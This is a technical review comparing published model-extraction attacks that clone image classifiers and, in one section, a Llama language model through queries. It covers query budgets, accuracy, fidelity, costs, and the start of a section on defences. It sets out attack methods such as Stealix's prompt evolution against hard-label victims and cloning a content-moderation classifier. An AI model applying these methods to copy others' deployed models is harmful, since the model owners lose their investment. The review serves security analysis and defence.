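| Dataset | Queries | Victim | Clone, hard labels | Clone, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.92% | 81.51% | 88.8% |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.26% | 69.97% | 83.9% |
| ImageFruit | 130 | 78.52% | 62.36% | 70.8% |
| ImageYellow | 50 | 90.82% | 64.14% | 82.4% |
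| ImageSquawk | 30 | 92.47% | 73.64% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.89% | 60.51% | 72.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.55% | 45.97% | 58.5% |

A budget of 30 queries is three per class, which is too few to teach a new network to recognise birds, so the clone must have learned nearly everything before the first query. The CIFAR-10 results show this directly, since the clone was already 80.6% accurate with no queries. Training on 5,000 hard labels added about one percentage point, and 200,000 queries raised accuracy to 87.86%.

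The zero-query clone is a separate classifier for the same task, trained on Stable Diffusion's images and labels, rather than a copy of the victim. A thief may not care, but the result is then weak evidence of how efficiently the attack uses queries. Shi and colleagues emphasise an average lead of 27.37 points over earlier attacks that had 100 times more queries. A comparison with the same clone before it queries the victim would be more informative, but they don't report one for the four ImageNet selections.

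CIFAR-100 gives better evidence that the queries matter, since the clone scored 45.5% there without queries and 60.51% with 150,000. The paper has no run that continues training on the prompt labels, so some of that gain could come from the additional training rather than the victim's labels. The soft-label results are also puzzling. On ImageYellow, replacing 50 hard labels with soft ones raised accuracy by 18 points, a large gain from so few images.

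The query budget also excludes the time and money spent making the images. In *Stealix*, described below, a simpler attack took 3.3 hours on one graphics processor to make 5,000 images, query the victim and train a clone. At that rate, 200,000 images would take more than five days. Newer generators are faster, but an attacker who pays an image service for each picture could easily spend more on the images than on 5,000 queries to the victim.

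### When the prompts miss

A class name can be a poor prompt. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2023) found that prompts made from class names gave a mixture of drawings, landscapes, close-ups and pictures of text. For some classes, a victim model trained on CIFAR-100 recognised fewer than 10% of the images.

Shao and colleagues address this by using a few queries to find good examples. The attacker queries the victim on each image and on a slightly noisy copy, and keeps the image if the answer hardly changes. Stable Diffusion then makes variations on the latent codes of the kept images. Shao and colleagues describe the test as finding images that probably belong to the victim's training data. The images can't belong to it, because Stable Diffusion has just generated them, but the test does find images well inside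 a class. For CIFAR-10, collecting ten images per class took 389 queries with soft labels and 269 with hard labels, a tiny fraction of the 500,000 used in the whole attack.

Better prompts help too. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write varied prompts for each class, specifying the subject, background, pose, lighting and style. With 10,000 queries to a classifier of 67 kinds of indoor scene, the clone reached 82.38%, compared with 74.70% without the language model.

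The victims in this study are large pretrained networks that their owners adapted with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. The attacker builds the clone by adapting a public network in the same way. In one version of the attack, the clone first trains on ten generated images per class, with the prompts as labels. The attacker then generates 1.5 images for every query in the round's budget. If the clone predicts the class named in an image's prompt with a confidence of at least 0.95, the image keeps that class as its label and needs no query. The attacker queries the victim on the remaining images, starting with those on which the clone is least confident.

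The next table compares this selective version with one that queries images at random. "Same base" means the attacker starts from the same pretrained network as the victim's owner did.

| Dataset | Victim | Same base, random | Same base, selective | Other base, random | Other base, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 88.09% | 75.35% | 73.23% | 45.70% | 50.14% |
| 256 kinds of object | 94.47% | 87.62% | 89.30% | 51.75% | 65.01% |
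| 67 indoor scenes | 85.52% | 82.38% | 82.61% | 59.18% | 65.07% |
| 101 dishes | 91.07% | 79.00% | 80.57% | 43.16% | 44.53% |
| 102 flowers | 98.66% | 93.74% | 87.46% | 59.29% | 61.16% |

These are good results for so few queries and so many classes, but they depend heavily on the base network. Changing it lowered the selective clone's accuracy by 18 to 36 points. The other base was also trained on a smaller dataset with a different method, so a mismatch with the victim may not be the only cause. With the same base as the victim, even randomly chosen public photographs gave a bird classifier with 70.95% accuracy and a food classifier with 82.53%, better than either synthetic version. Clones reached up to 96.60% of their victim's accuracy with the same base, on indoor scenes, and up to 76.09% with a different base. The abstract, however, reports success of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone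 scenarios", meaning with different bases.

Selective querying helped on all five datasets when the bases differed, but with the same base it lowered accuracy on birds and flowers.

### Evolving prompts in Stealix

The attacks above need the names of the victim's classes. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who doesn't have these names and can't write good prompts, but has one real image of each class. Most attackers with public photographs would have more images, but the *Stealix* attacker's images are exactly the kind the victim handles. The victim returns only hard labels.

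Stealix finds prompts by trial and error. For each class $c$, the attacker looks for a prompt $p$ that matches images the victim puts in the class and doesn't match images it puts elsewhere. An image encoder $I$ and a text encoder $T$ turn pictures and prompts into comparable vectors, and each example image $x$ contributes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x,p)=\begin{cases}1-\cos\big(I(x),T(p)\big) & \text{if } V(x)=c\\[2pt] \max\big(0,\cos(I(x),T(p))\big) & \text{if } V(x)\neq c\end{cases}$$

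The attacker starts with the real image alone, optimises ten prompts, makes ten images from each and queries the victim on all 100. *Prompt consistency* is the share of a prompt's images that the victim assigns to the intended class. The attacker then optimises the next generation of prompts using new combinations of examples, drawn mostly from those that produced the most consistent prompts. Each combination contains a real image, a synthetic image that the victim put in the class and a synthetic image that it didn't. A budget of 500 queries per class allows five generations. The clone then trains on all the images and labels, so the queries used to score the prompts also provide its training data.

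In one case, the real image for the class "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt produced images of dogs, and the victim classified none of them as a person. With one of these images as a negative example, a later prompt reached 100% consistency. The prompts are mostly gibberish to a human reader.

Zhuang and colleagues tested Stealix on EuroSAT (satellite pictures of ten types of land), PASCAL VOC (photographs labelled by their largest object), CIFAR-10 and ten classes from DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches and paintings. Real Guidance prompts Stable Diffusion with the class name and the same real image. All three attacks in the table used 500 queries per class.

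| | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
| Stealix | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Stealix, prompts from the real image only | 60.1% | 26.7% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| Real Guidance | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |

Evolving the prompts added 6 to 16 points over fitting them to the real image alone, but the clones were still far less accurate than their victims.

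Stealix's clone reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, while Shi and colleagues' clone reached 80.6% with none. The number of training images probably accounts for much of the difference, because when Shi and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained only on the 5,000 images they had queried, accuracy fell to 47.9%. But more images don't always help. Zhuang and colleagues also ran ASPKD, which makes 5,000 images per class, queries a tenth of them and guesses the labels of the rest. Its clone reached only 27.1%.

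They also reran DFME with 20 million queries on CIFAR-10. Its clone reached 87.4% accuracy with soft labels, close to the original result. Accuracy fell to 76.4% when they rounded the images to ordinary 8-bit values, and to 23.7% when the victim also returned only hard labels. This is further reason to doubt the DFME scores in *DiMEx*.

### Satellite, medical and other specialised images

CIFAR-10 is an easy test for a pretrained generator, which was trained on vast numbers of images of cats and trucks. The high zero-query accuracy measures how much of the victim model's subject matter the generator already covers.

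Satellite images are harder, partly because most images that Stable Diffusion makes from class names such as "river" or "highway" aren't views from above. Even "an aerial view of a residential area" had a prompt consistency of only 8.8%. Stealix found a prompt with 71.0%, so the generator could make suitable satellite images when given the right prompt.

The victim's labels also help more when the generator's images don't match the intended class. Zhuang and colleagues tested DA-Fusion, which makes variations on the one real image. On EuroSAT, the clone's accuracy was 59.0% when it was trained on the victim's labels and 29.9% when it was trained on the intended classes, which requires no queries.

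Medical images expose a limit that better prompts can't fix. The team tested two datasets with 500 queries per class: PatchCamelyon, for detecting tumours in tissue samples, and RetinaMNIST, for grading diabetic eye disease on five levels.

| Source of queries | PatchCamelyon | RetinaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's accuracy | 91.2% | 61.7% |
| Victim's own training images | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Stealix | 62.2% | 58.0% |
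| Real Guidance | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50.0% | 56.1% |

On tissue samples, the accuracy of Stealix's clone was only 12 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and evolving the prompts was hardly better than using the class name as the prompt. On retina images, the clone reached 94% of the victim's accuracy, but using photographs of animals and vehicles instead gave 91%, so this result can't establish that the generator had learned what retinas look like. Stable Diffusion also had difficulty producing anything that looked like a retina.

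A generator may also be unable to produce images that its developers deliberately excluded. Zhuang and colleagues copied a public classifier that flags sexual content and was trained on private data. Real Guidance couldn't produce images of the flagged class, and its clone scored 50%, the same as guessing. Stealix's clone scored 73.0% with 1,000 queries, compared with 92.0% for the victim. The test set had only 200 images.

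Thesia and Suthar motivate DiMEx with medical and industrial imaging, where public photographs are least likely to help, but all five of their datasets show everyday subjects such as house numbers, road signs and animals.

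## What fewer queries cost in accuracy and fidelity

The attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table below used between 5,000 and 38.4 million queries, but the one with the smallest budget isn't necessarily the most efficient. Some attackers start with photographs or a pretrained image generator, and some receive probabilities while others receive only the top class, so the table lists these conditions with each result. One of the attacks has not been described earlier in this report. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) generated images with Stable Diffusion, used the clone to help choose which ones to send, and started the clone from weights trained on ImageNet.

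| Attack | Queries | Labels | Outside data | Victim | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 30 million | Soft | None | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| DFME | 20 million | Soft | None | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Dual Student | 20 million | Soft | None | 95.5% | 91.34% |
| DFMS-SL | 20 million | Soft | Drawn shapes | 95.59% | 91.24% |
| DisGUIDE | 20 million | Soft | None | 95.54% | 94.02% |
| E3 | 100,000 | Soft | ImageNet photographs, class names | 94.97% | 94.37% |
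| DFHL-RS | 38.4 million | Hard | None | 82.57% | 77.86% |
| Dual Student | 20 million | Hard | None | 95.5% | 78.72% |
| MetaDFME | 10 million | Hard | None | 95.55% | 85.24% |
| DisGUIDE | 8 million | Hard | None | 95.54% | 87.93% |
| DFMS-HL | 8 million | Hard | Drawn shapes | 95.59% | 84.51% |
| DFMS-HL | 8 million | Hard | Photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 95.59% | 92.06% |
| IDEAL, as published | 250,000 | Hard | None | 93.85% | 68.82% |
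| Oliynyk and colleagues | 10,000 | Hard | Stable Diffusion, ImageNet weights | 93.61% | 78.51% |
| Marich | 8,429 | Hard | ImageNet photographs | 91.82% | 56.11% |
| Shi and colleagues | 5,000 | Hard | Stable Diffusion, class names | 93.92% | 81.51% |
| Stealix | 5,000 | Hard | Stable Diffusion, one real image per class | 93.8% | 49.6% |

Every clone in the table with accuracy above 80% took at least 8 million queries or used outside images. DisGUIDE came closest to an exception, matching DFME's 88.1% after 3.13 million soft labels.

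### Which results can be compared

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another. They had to infer most attackers' assumptions from the experiments, because few papers state them and some of the stated assumptions don't match what was tested.

The fairest comparison in the table is between DFME, Dual Student and DisGUIDE with soft labels. All three used 20 million queries and no outside data to copy a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18, so the rise in clone accuracy from 88.1% to 94.02% reflects better methods. Two other pairs of rows differ in only one condition. Dual Student's clone was 12.6 points less accurate with hard labels than with soft ones, and DFMS-HL's was 7.6 points more accurate with photographs than with drawn shapes.

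Most other pairs differ in several conditions. DFHL-RS's victim is a robust classifier, which explains its low accuracy. The attacks that use Stable Diffusion can't be ranked either, because Shi and colleagues generated 200,000 images from the class names, while the Stealix attacker didn't know those names.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, varying the attacker's access to the victim while keeping the budget at 250,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 2 million for CIFAR-100. It included CMI, a data-free method that needs the victim's weights.

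| What the attacker has | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, weights and soft labels | 94.34% | 76.87% |
| Weights and soft labels (CMI) | 92.22% | 74.47% |
| Weights and hard labels (CMI, adapted) | 76.17% | 63.45% |
| Soft labels only (DFME) | 51.28% | 39.12% |

An attacker who had the weights but not the training data lost only about two points of accuracy. Removing access to the weights as well lowered accuracy by a further 41 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on CIFAR-100. CMI and DFME are different methods, so the missing weights may not account for the whole drop. But an attacker with the weights can compute exact gradients and use them to make good training images, and E3's result suggests that real photographs serve the same purpose. An attacker who has neither weights nor photographs has to compensate with queries.

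### How far DFME's score moves

Many papers measure their savings against DFME, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies widely depending on who ran it:

| Run by | Queries | Labels | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 20 million | Soft | 88.1% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 20 million | Soft | 87.4% |
| Liu, Wen and colleagues | 20 million | Soft | 86.9% |
| Miura and colleagues | 20 million | Soft | 80.6% |
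| Nguyen and colleagues | 30 million | Soft | 59.09% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20 million | Soft | 40.61% |
| Beetham and colleagues | 20 million | Hard | 68.40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 million | Unclear | 57.94% |

Hard labels could explain DFME's score of 57.94%. Zhang and colleagues don't specify in their main text which labels DFME received in that run, but it received hard labels in their main comparison on CIFAR-10. With hard labels, DFME reached 37.91% in their experiments with 250,000 queries and 68.40% in Beetham and colleagues' with 20 million, so 57.94% with 10 million would be consistent with hard labels. If the labels were soft, the score is about 27 points lower than expected, since Truong and colleagues reached 85% with about as many queries.

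The victims in E3's experiments return probabilities, so label type can't explain DFME's 40.61%. Repeated runs varied by only about 2.4 points, so one unlucky run can't explain it either. Zhu and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-34, which is closer to the original experiment, and DFME did even worse, at 31.18%. They don't discuss the discrepancy.

Details of the set-up can change accuracy this much. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, rounding the queries to ordinary 8-bit images lowered DFME's accuracy by 11 points, and Nguyen and colleagues got their low score after they stopped matching the generator's output to the victim's input range. Something similar may have happened in the E3 experiments, but nobody has shown that it did. Three independent teams got results within about 1.5 points of each other, so 87–88% is the best estimate of DFME's accuracy when it works properly.

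Figures can also change when researchers copy them into comparison tables. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues list DFMS-SL's 91.24% as the result of 8 million queries, but the attack used 20 million. They also give 71.65% for Marich at about 8,400 queries, whereas Karmakar and Basu report 56.11%.

A claim such as "0.02 times the budget" shows a gain in efficiency only if the clone trained on fewer queries is at least as accurate and the queries were counted correctly. IDEAL's 0.02 meets the accuracy condition only against the weak DFME run that reached 57.94%. IDEAL's clone scored 63.77% after 200,000 queries, more than 20 points below a properly working DFME with soft labels. The real saving depends on when DFME first reaches 63.77%. In Beetham and colleagues' run, DFME passed 75% after 4.89 million queries, so the ratio would be at least 0.04, double the claimed figure.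 This calculation also uses IDEAL's own query count, which *CaBaGe* found to be too low.

E3's corresponding figure is 0.005, or 100,000 queries compared with 20 million, and it passes both checks. Its clone scores 94.37%, higher than any published DFME result, including the 89.9% from 30 million queries. But the saving depends on having photographs, so it reflects their value as much as the quality of the method.

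### How accuracy changes with the budget

Comparing a single method's results at several budgets avoids most of these problems. DFME's clone was 10.5 points less accurate than its victim after about 10 million queries, 7.4 points after 20 million and 5.6 after 30 million. Tripling the budget roughly halved the gap. If that pattern continued, the clone would need around 600 million queries to come within one point of the victim, though three measurements are too few to extrapolate far with confidence. At $0.00025 per query, the lowest price on Amazon's list for image labelling, the second 10 million queries would cost about $800 per point of accuracy gained and the third about $1,400.

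The first of those measurements partly reflects the training schedule. Truong and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.3 after 10%, 30% and 50% of training, so in a run of 20 million queries the last cut comes at 10 million. The clone first reached 85% just after that cut, at 10.04 million queries with one random direction and 10.02 million with three. A run planned for 8 million queries would make the cuts earlier and might well reach 85% sooner. Query budgets estimated from the middle of a long run are therefore probably too high.

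Yuan and colleagues halved the budget of DFHL-RS, from 38.4 million queries to 19.2 million, in three ways:

| What they halved | Clone updates | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150,000 | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| Images per batch | 150,000 | 75.79% | 36.42% |
| Clone updates per epoch | 75,000 | 74.07% | 35.19% |
| Epochs | 75,000 | 73.81% | 34.73% |

The reported loss from halving the query budget, roughly 2% in clean accuracy and 3% in robust accuracy, applies only to using smaller batches. The other two ways of halving it lowered accuracy by about 4 and 4.5 points. Only smaller batches kept the number of clone updates the same, so about half of the loss in the other cases seems to come from training the clone less rather than from having fewer labels. DFHL-RS doesn't store its labels. If it did, the attacker could make up the missing updates by training on them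 again without making more queries, and halving the budget might then lower accuracy by only about two points.

The quality of the images limits what a larger budget can achieve. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk and colleagues) varied both image quality and budget, using hard labels and a ResNet-18 clone that started from ImageNet weights. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but is larger, combining CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs. The first three accuracy columns are for a victim trained from scratch, and the last is for one that also started from ImageNet weights.

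| Queries | CIFAR-10 training images | CINIC-10 images | Synthetic images | Synthetic images, pretrained victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.31% | 71.32% | 66.06% | 66.83% |
| 5,000 | 89.11% | 82.19% | 69.44% | 71.97% |
| 10,000 | 92.01% | 84.83% | 73.72% | 70.46% |
| 20,000 | 93.35% | 87.32% | 76.31% | 69.01% |
| 45,000 | 95.29% | 89.43% | 77.10% | 73.81% |

A thousand real training images produced a better clone than 45,000 synthetic ones. Against the pretrained victim, the clone's accuracy fell by three points as the budget rose from 5,000 to 20,000 synthetic queries. Using the clone to choose the images raised accuracy at 10,000 queries from 73.72% to 78.51%, but doubling the budget to 20,000 added only 0.4 points.

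The ImageNet weights also accounted for much of the agreement with the victim at small budgets. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a smaller network, SimpleNet, from scratch on the same synthetic images. After 1,000 queries it agreed with the victim on 24.58% of test images, compared with 66.32% for the pretrained ResNet-18. After 45,000 queries the figures were 68.34% and 77.28%. The two networks also differ in design, but SimpleNet can reach over 90% on CIFAR-10 with enough real data, so its size isn't the main obstacle. Oliynyk and colleagues describe their attack as the first effective data-free one to use fewer queries than the victim had training images. It is data-free in the sense that the attacker sends the victim no photographs, but the attacker still benefits from the huge image collections used to train Stable Diffusion and produce the ImageNet weights.

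### Ten classes and a hundred

The next table gives the clone's accuracy divided by the victim's for the same attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The DFMS-HL figures are for drawn shapes.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10 queries | Ratio | CIFAR-100 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | Soft | 100,000 | 0.99 | 100,000 | 0.94 |
| DisGUIDE | Soft | 20 million | 0.98 | 10 million | 0.90 |
| DisGUIDE | Hard | 8 million | 0.92 | 10 million | 0.76 |
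| MetaDFME | Hard | 10 million | 0.89 | 10 million | 0.73 |
| DFMS-HL | Hard | 8 million | 0.88 | 10 million | 0.55 |
| Shi and colleagues | Hard | 5,000 | 0.87 | 150,000 | 0.76 |
| IDEAL, as published | Hard | 250,000 | 0.73 | 2 million | 0.41 |
| DFHL-RS | Hard | 38.4 million | 0.94 | 76.8 million | 0.92 |

The clones lose much more on CIFAR-100 when the labels are hard. Part of the reason is that each class gets fewer queries. MetaDFME had a million queries per class on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on CIFAR-100. The clone must also tell apart 4,950 pairs of classes on CIFAR-100, compared with 45 on CIFAR-10, and a hard label doesn't indicate which of the other 99 classes the victim treats as similar.

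*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* presents DFMS-HL as the first attack of its kind to scale to 100 classes and describes its query budget as low. The 0.55 result suggests that the attack scaled only partly, and its budget of 10 million queries is low only compared with even larger ones.

DFHL-RS is an apparent exception. Its CIFAR-100 victim was only 56.76% accurate, so there was less to copy, and the attack had twice as many queries as on CIFAR-10. Its ratio for robust accuracy still fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

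Query budgets measured on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to harder tasks. There is little published evidence that an attacker can make a good copy of a classifier with hundreds of classes using only hard labels and no outside images.

### What accuracy leaves out

Most papers report only accuracy. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists 14 earlier attacks that used only artificial data, and fidelity was measured for just one of them. Accuracy and fidelity differ only on inputs the victim gets wrong, but those mistakes distinguish a copy of the victim from any other good classifier.

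Oliynyk and colleagues separate the two cases. If $J$ is the share of test images that both models classify correctly, $F$ the fidelity and $A_V$ the victim's accuracy, then

$$\text{correct answers repeated}=\frac{J}{A_V},\qquad \text{mistakes repeated}=\frac{F-J}{1-A_V}$$

The following figures apply these formulas to their ResNet-18 clones after 45,000 queries. The victim was 93.61% accurate.

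| Query images | Clone's accuracy | Fidelity | Correct answers repeated | Mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 95.29% | 93.40% | 97.7% | 29.9% |
| CINIC-10 images | 89.43% | 89.64% | 92.8% | 43.2% |
| Synthetic images | 77.10% | 77.28% | 80.1% | 36.6% |

The most accurate clone repeated the smallest share of the victim's mistakes. It was also more accurate than the victim, which no faithful copy could be. The likely reason is that a classifier rarely mislabels its own training images, so its labels for them are nearly always correct and reveal almost nothing about its errors. In effect, the attacker used the victim to label a dataset and then trained an independent classifier. This works well for an attacker who wants an accurate model, but the clone is less useful for learning where the victim fails than its accuracy suggests.

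Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits the fidelity an attacker can reach, because the victim's mistakes are hard to copy. This is a tendency rather than a strict limit, since one of their clones reached 91.95% fidelity to a victim with 91.76% accuracy.

*Transferability* is the share of adversarial examples made with the clone that also fool the victim. It matters most for reconnaissance, and it doesn't always rise with accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues' clone was only 61.9% accurate, yet 98.0% of its adversarial examples fooled the victim. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues' clones were mostly more accurate than that, but their transferability ranged from 0% to 16%. They suspect the cause is DeepFool, the method they used to make the examples, which looks for the smallest change that fools the clone. An example that barely crosses the clone's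 decision boundary can fail to cross the victim's if the two boundaries differ even slightly.

Success therefore depends on how much the attacker may alter each image, as Yuan and colleagues found with a robust CIFAR-10 victim model. Each limit below is the most that any pixel value may change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Adversarial examples made with | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own weights | 13.54% | 31.25% | 49.02% |
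| A robust classifier trained on the victim's data | 10.27% | 24.33% | 40.44% |
| DFHL-RS's clone | 10.54% | 24.59% | 39.25% |
| DFMS-HL's clone | 6.11% | 14.52% | 23.93% |
| DFME's clone | 3.71% | 9.06% | 15.80% |

Tripling the limit almost quadrupled the success rate of DFHL-RS's clone, so a transferability figure means little without the limit. The classifier in the second row is a useful control because it learned from the victim's training data rather than its outputs, yet its adversarial examples worked as well as those from the best clone. High transferability thus shows that two models have similar weaknesses, which can happen even if neither copied the other.

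### Costs outside the query budget

Query budgets normally count one successful run with settings that already work. Finding those settings takes more queries. Testing all five published values for IDEAL's number of generator steps on CIFAR-10, for instance, would take 1.25 million queries instead of 250,000. The budgets also leave out failed attempts, such as Truong and colleagues' attempt to reproduce MAZE, which would have taken an attacker 20 million queries.

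An attacker needs to measure the clone's progress to compare settings, but synthetic images are a poor way to do it. Oliynyk and colleagues set aside 5,000 synthetic images as a test. After 1,000 queries, the clone agreed with the victim on 91.22% of them but on only 66.32% of real test images. After 45,000 queries, the figures were 92.94% and 77.28%. Agreement on real images had risen by about 11 points, but the attacker would have seen a rise of less than two. Measuring agreement also takes another 5,000 queries to the victim, five times the smallest budget in the experiment. An attacker could avoid those queries by scoring the clone against the classes the images were meant to show, but that score was just as misleading.

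CINIC-10 images, by contrast, led the attacker to underestimate agreement because they are harder than CIFAR-10 images. One clone agreed with the victim on 89.64% of real test images but on only 77.88% of the attacker's CINIC-10 images.

A small set of real labelled images would solve the problem, as long as it isn't too small. If a clone's true accuracy is 88%, an estimate from 100 images would typically be off by about three points, and an estimate from 1,000 images by about one. Anyone with 1,000 real images could also send them to the victim model, which in the experiments above produced a better clone than any number of synthetic queries up to 45,000.

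Query counts also leave out computation. Truong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 victim with 200 passes over 50,000 images, or 10 million image presentations. DFME's clone trains on 14.3 million labelled images, so the attacker does more training than the owner did, even without counting the generator. DFHL-RS needs far more computation. It takes ten gradient steps to alter each of its 38.4 million queries, which adds 384 million gradient computations to the work of training the clone. Yuan and colleagues compare this with adversarial training, which is also slow, so an attacker who copies a robust classifier may save little computing time.

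An attack that uses fewer queries can require more computation. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, IDEAL made 80 times fewer queries than DFME but took twice as long. An attacker who pays little per query and a lot for graphics processors might prefer the larger query budget.

### Whether copying is cheaper than training

Shafran et al. argue that papers on model extraction overstate the threat because they rarely compare its cost with that of building the model honestly. If the owner labels $n$ images and the attacker sends $n_a$ queries, extraction saves money only when

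$$n_a\,(p_a + c_a) \;<\; n\,(p + c)$$

where $p$ is the price of a label, $c$ is the cost of collecting an image, and the subscript $a$ marks the attacker's costs. Training costs would come on top for both sides.

Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost an estimated $2,000 with Google Cloud or $2,400 with Amazon's SageMaker. This assumes that collecting the images costs nothing, since photographs of cats and trucks are free online. An attacker who makes 20 million synthetic queries would then break even at $2,400 ÷ 20 million, or $0.00012 per query. That is less than half the lowest price on Amazon's image-labelling list, so DFME would lose money. An attacker who needs only 3,000 real images could pay up to $0.80 per label.

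The same calculation shows which later attacks could be worth the money. At $0.001 per query, $2,400 buys 2.4 million queries. DisGUIDE needed more than that just to match DFME's accuracy, and DFHL-RS needed 16 times as many. E3's 100,000 queries would cost $100, and training a clone on Stable Diffusion images with 5,000 queries would cost $5 plus the cost of making the images.

It is reasonable to assume that data is free to collect for CIFAR-10, but not for the models that data-free attacks are supposed to threaten. If 50,000 medical scans cost $5 each to obtain and label, the owner would have spent $250,000. For the same amount, an attacker could make 20 million queries at up to $0.0125 each. The economic case for data-free extraction is strongest for private data of this kind. But in the experiments with specialised medical images, clones did little better than guessing on tissue samples,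 so there is little reason to think that current methods would succeed.

Shafran et al. also argue more generally that knowing the victim's data matters more than choosing queries cleverly. They illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary is a single straight line through the origin. The attacker can find its slope from two well-chosen points anywhere, including regions where no customer ever sends an input. If the boundary bends once on each side of the region customers use, the attacker has five numbers to find and needs at least six points. With two bends on each side, the attacker needs at least ten points. An attacker who doesn't know which region customers use has to learn the whole boundary.

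They estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of falling in the region that matters for their CIFAR-10 models, so about two of 20 million random queries would land there. However, DFME produced an 88% accurate clone from images that look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, and random noise was enough to copy most of an SVHN classifier. An ordinary victim's answers outside that region must therefore reveal a good deal about its behaviour inside it. The argument that attackers need prior knowledge is strongest for victims whose answers outside the region are uninformative, and most classifiers aren't like that by default.

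Zhu and colleagues respond to the cost objection with E3, which copied a CIFAR-10 classifier almost perfectly using general photographs from ImageNet. Shafran et al. could answer that these photographs are a form of prior knowledge, because many of them show cats, birds and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

The 10,000 queries in *Attackers Can Do Better* would cost only $10, but this doesn't refute the objection, because the right comparison for a thief is with the best classifier they could train without the victim. Shi and colleagues' clone used 200,000 images but no queries, and reached 80.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.51% from 10,000 queries. The victim's labels also added little information. Oliynyk and colleagues' victim gave the intended class for 91.4% of the synthetic images, so at that rate 10,000 queries would correct only about 860 labels.

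### Larger budgets for copying language models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested whether more queries help when the victim is a language model that returns only text. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each clone started as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran four attacks with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries:

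- SeqKD trains the clone directly on the victim's answers.
- SODA starts from SeqKD's clone and trains it to prefer the victim's answers to its own.
- Model Leeching keeps only the answer text that it extracts from each response.
- QEDKS begins with a few seed questions and writes new ones from templates and from the victim's answers.

Most of the questions in these attacks come from public datasets, so the attacks aren't data-free in the sense used for images. Accuracy in the table is the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Fidelity is the similarity in meaning between the clone's and the victim's answers to 3,000 other prompts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated texts score about 0.

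| Attack | Accuracy: 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity: 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Increasing the query budget a hundredfold raised accuracy by 0.6 points for SODA and lowered it for the other three attacks. Fidelity fell sharply for every attack except QEDKS. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect of a larger budget depends on how the attacker collects and uses the answers.

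The clone starts as a Llama model that already did well on such tests, which probably explains much of the flat accuracy. SeqKD makes one pass over the answers and updates the clone once for every 32, so 100 queries allow only three or four updates, and the clone must still be almost the same as the original model. All four attacks have similar scores at 100 queries, as one would expect if none had yet changed the model much. Training could easily make the Llama clone worse, whereas an image clone that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its queries.

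Model Leeching's fidelity drops because a clone trained on bare answers stops writing full responses like the victim's. SeqKD's drop is harder to explain, because it trains on complete responses. Its clone also became more repetitive as the budget rose from 100 to 10,000 queries, with the share of four-word sequences that repeated earlier ones in the same response rising from 12% to 46%. This looks more like a training fault than something the clone learned from the victim. Liu and colleagues kept each attack's settings the same at every budget and always used the final version of the clone, so an attacker who tuned the settings or stopped training earlier might have avoided the drop in fidelity.

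## Defences that make each query worth less or cost more

A provider can reduce what an attacker gets from a query budget in four ways. It can put less information in each answer, give wrong answers to suspicious inputs, charge more per query, or detect the attack before the attacker uses up the budget. All four can also make the service worse for honest customers, so a defence has to be judged on how much it harms them as well as on how much it degrades the clone.

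### Less information in each answer

The simplest defence is to return only hard labels. This stops an attacker from estimating the victim's gradient, and it lowered the accuracy of DFME's CIFAR-10 clone by about 20 points. DisGUIDE doesn't need that gradient, and its clone lost only about five points. Honest customers also lose the confidence scores, which they may need to decide which predictions a person should check.

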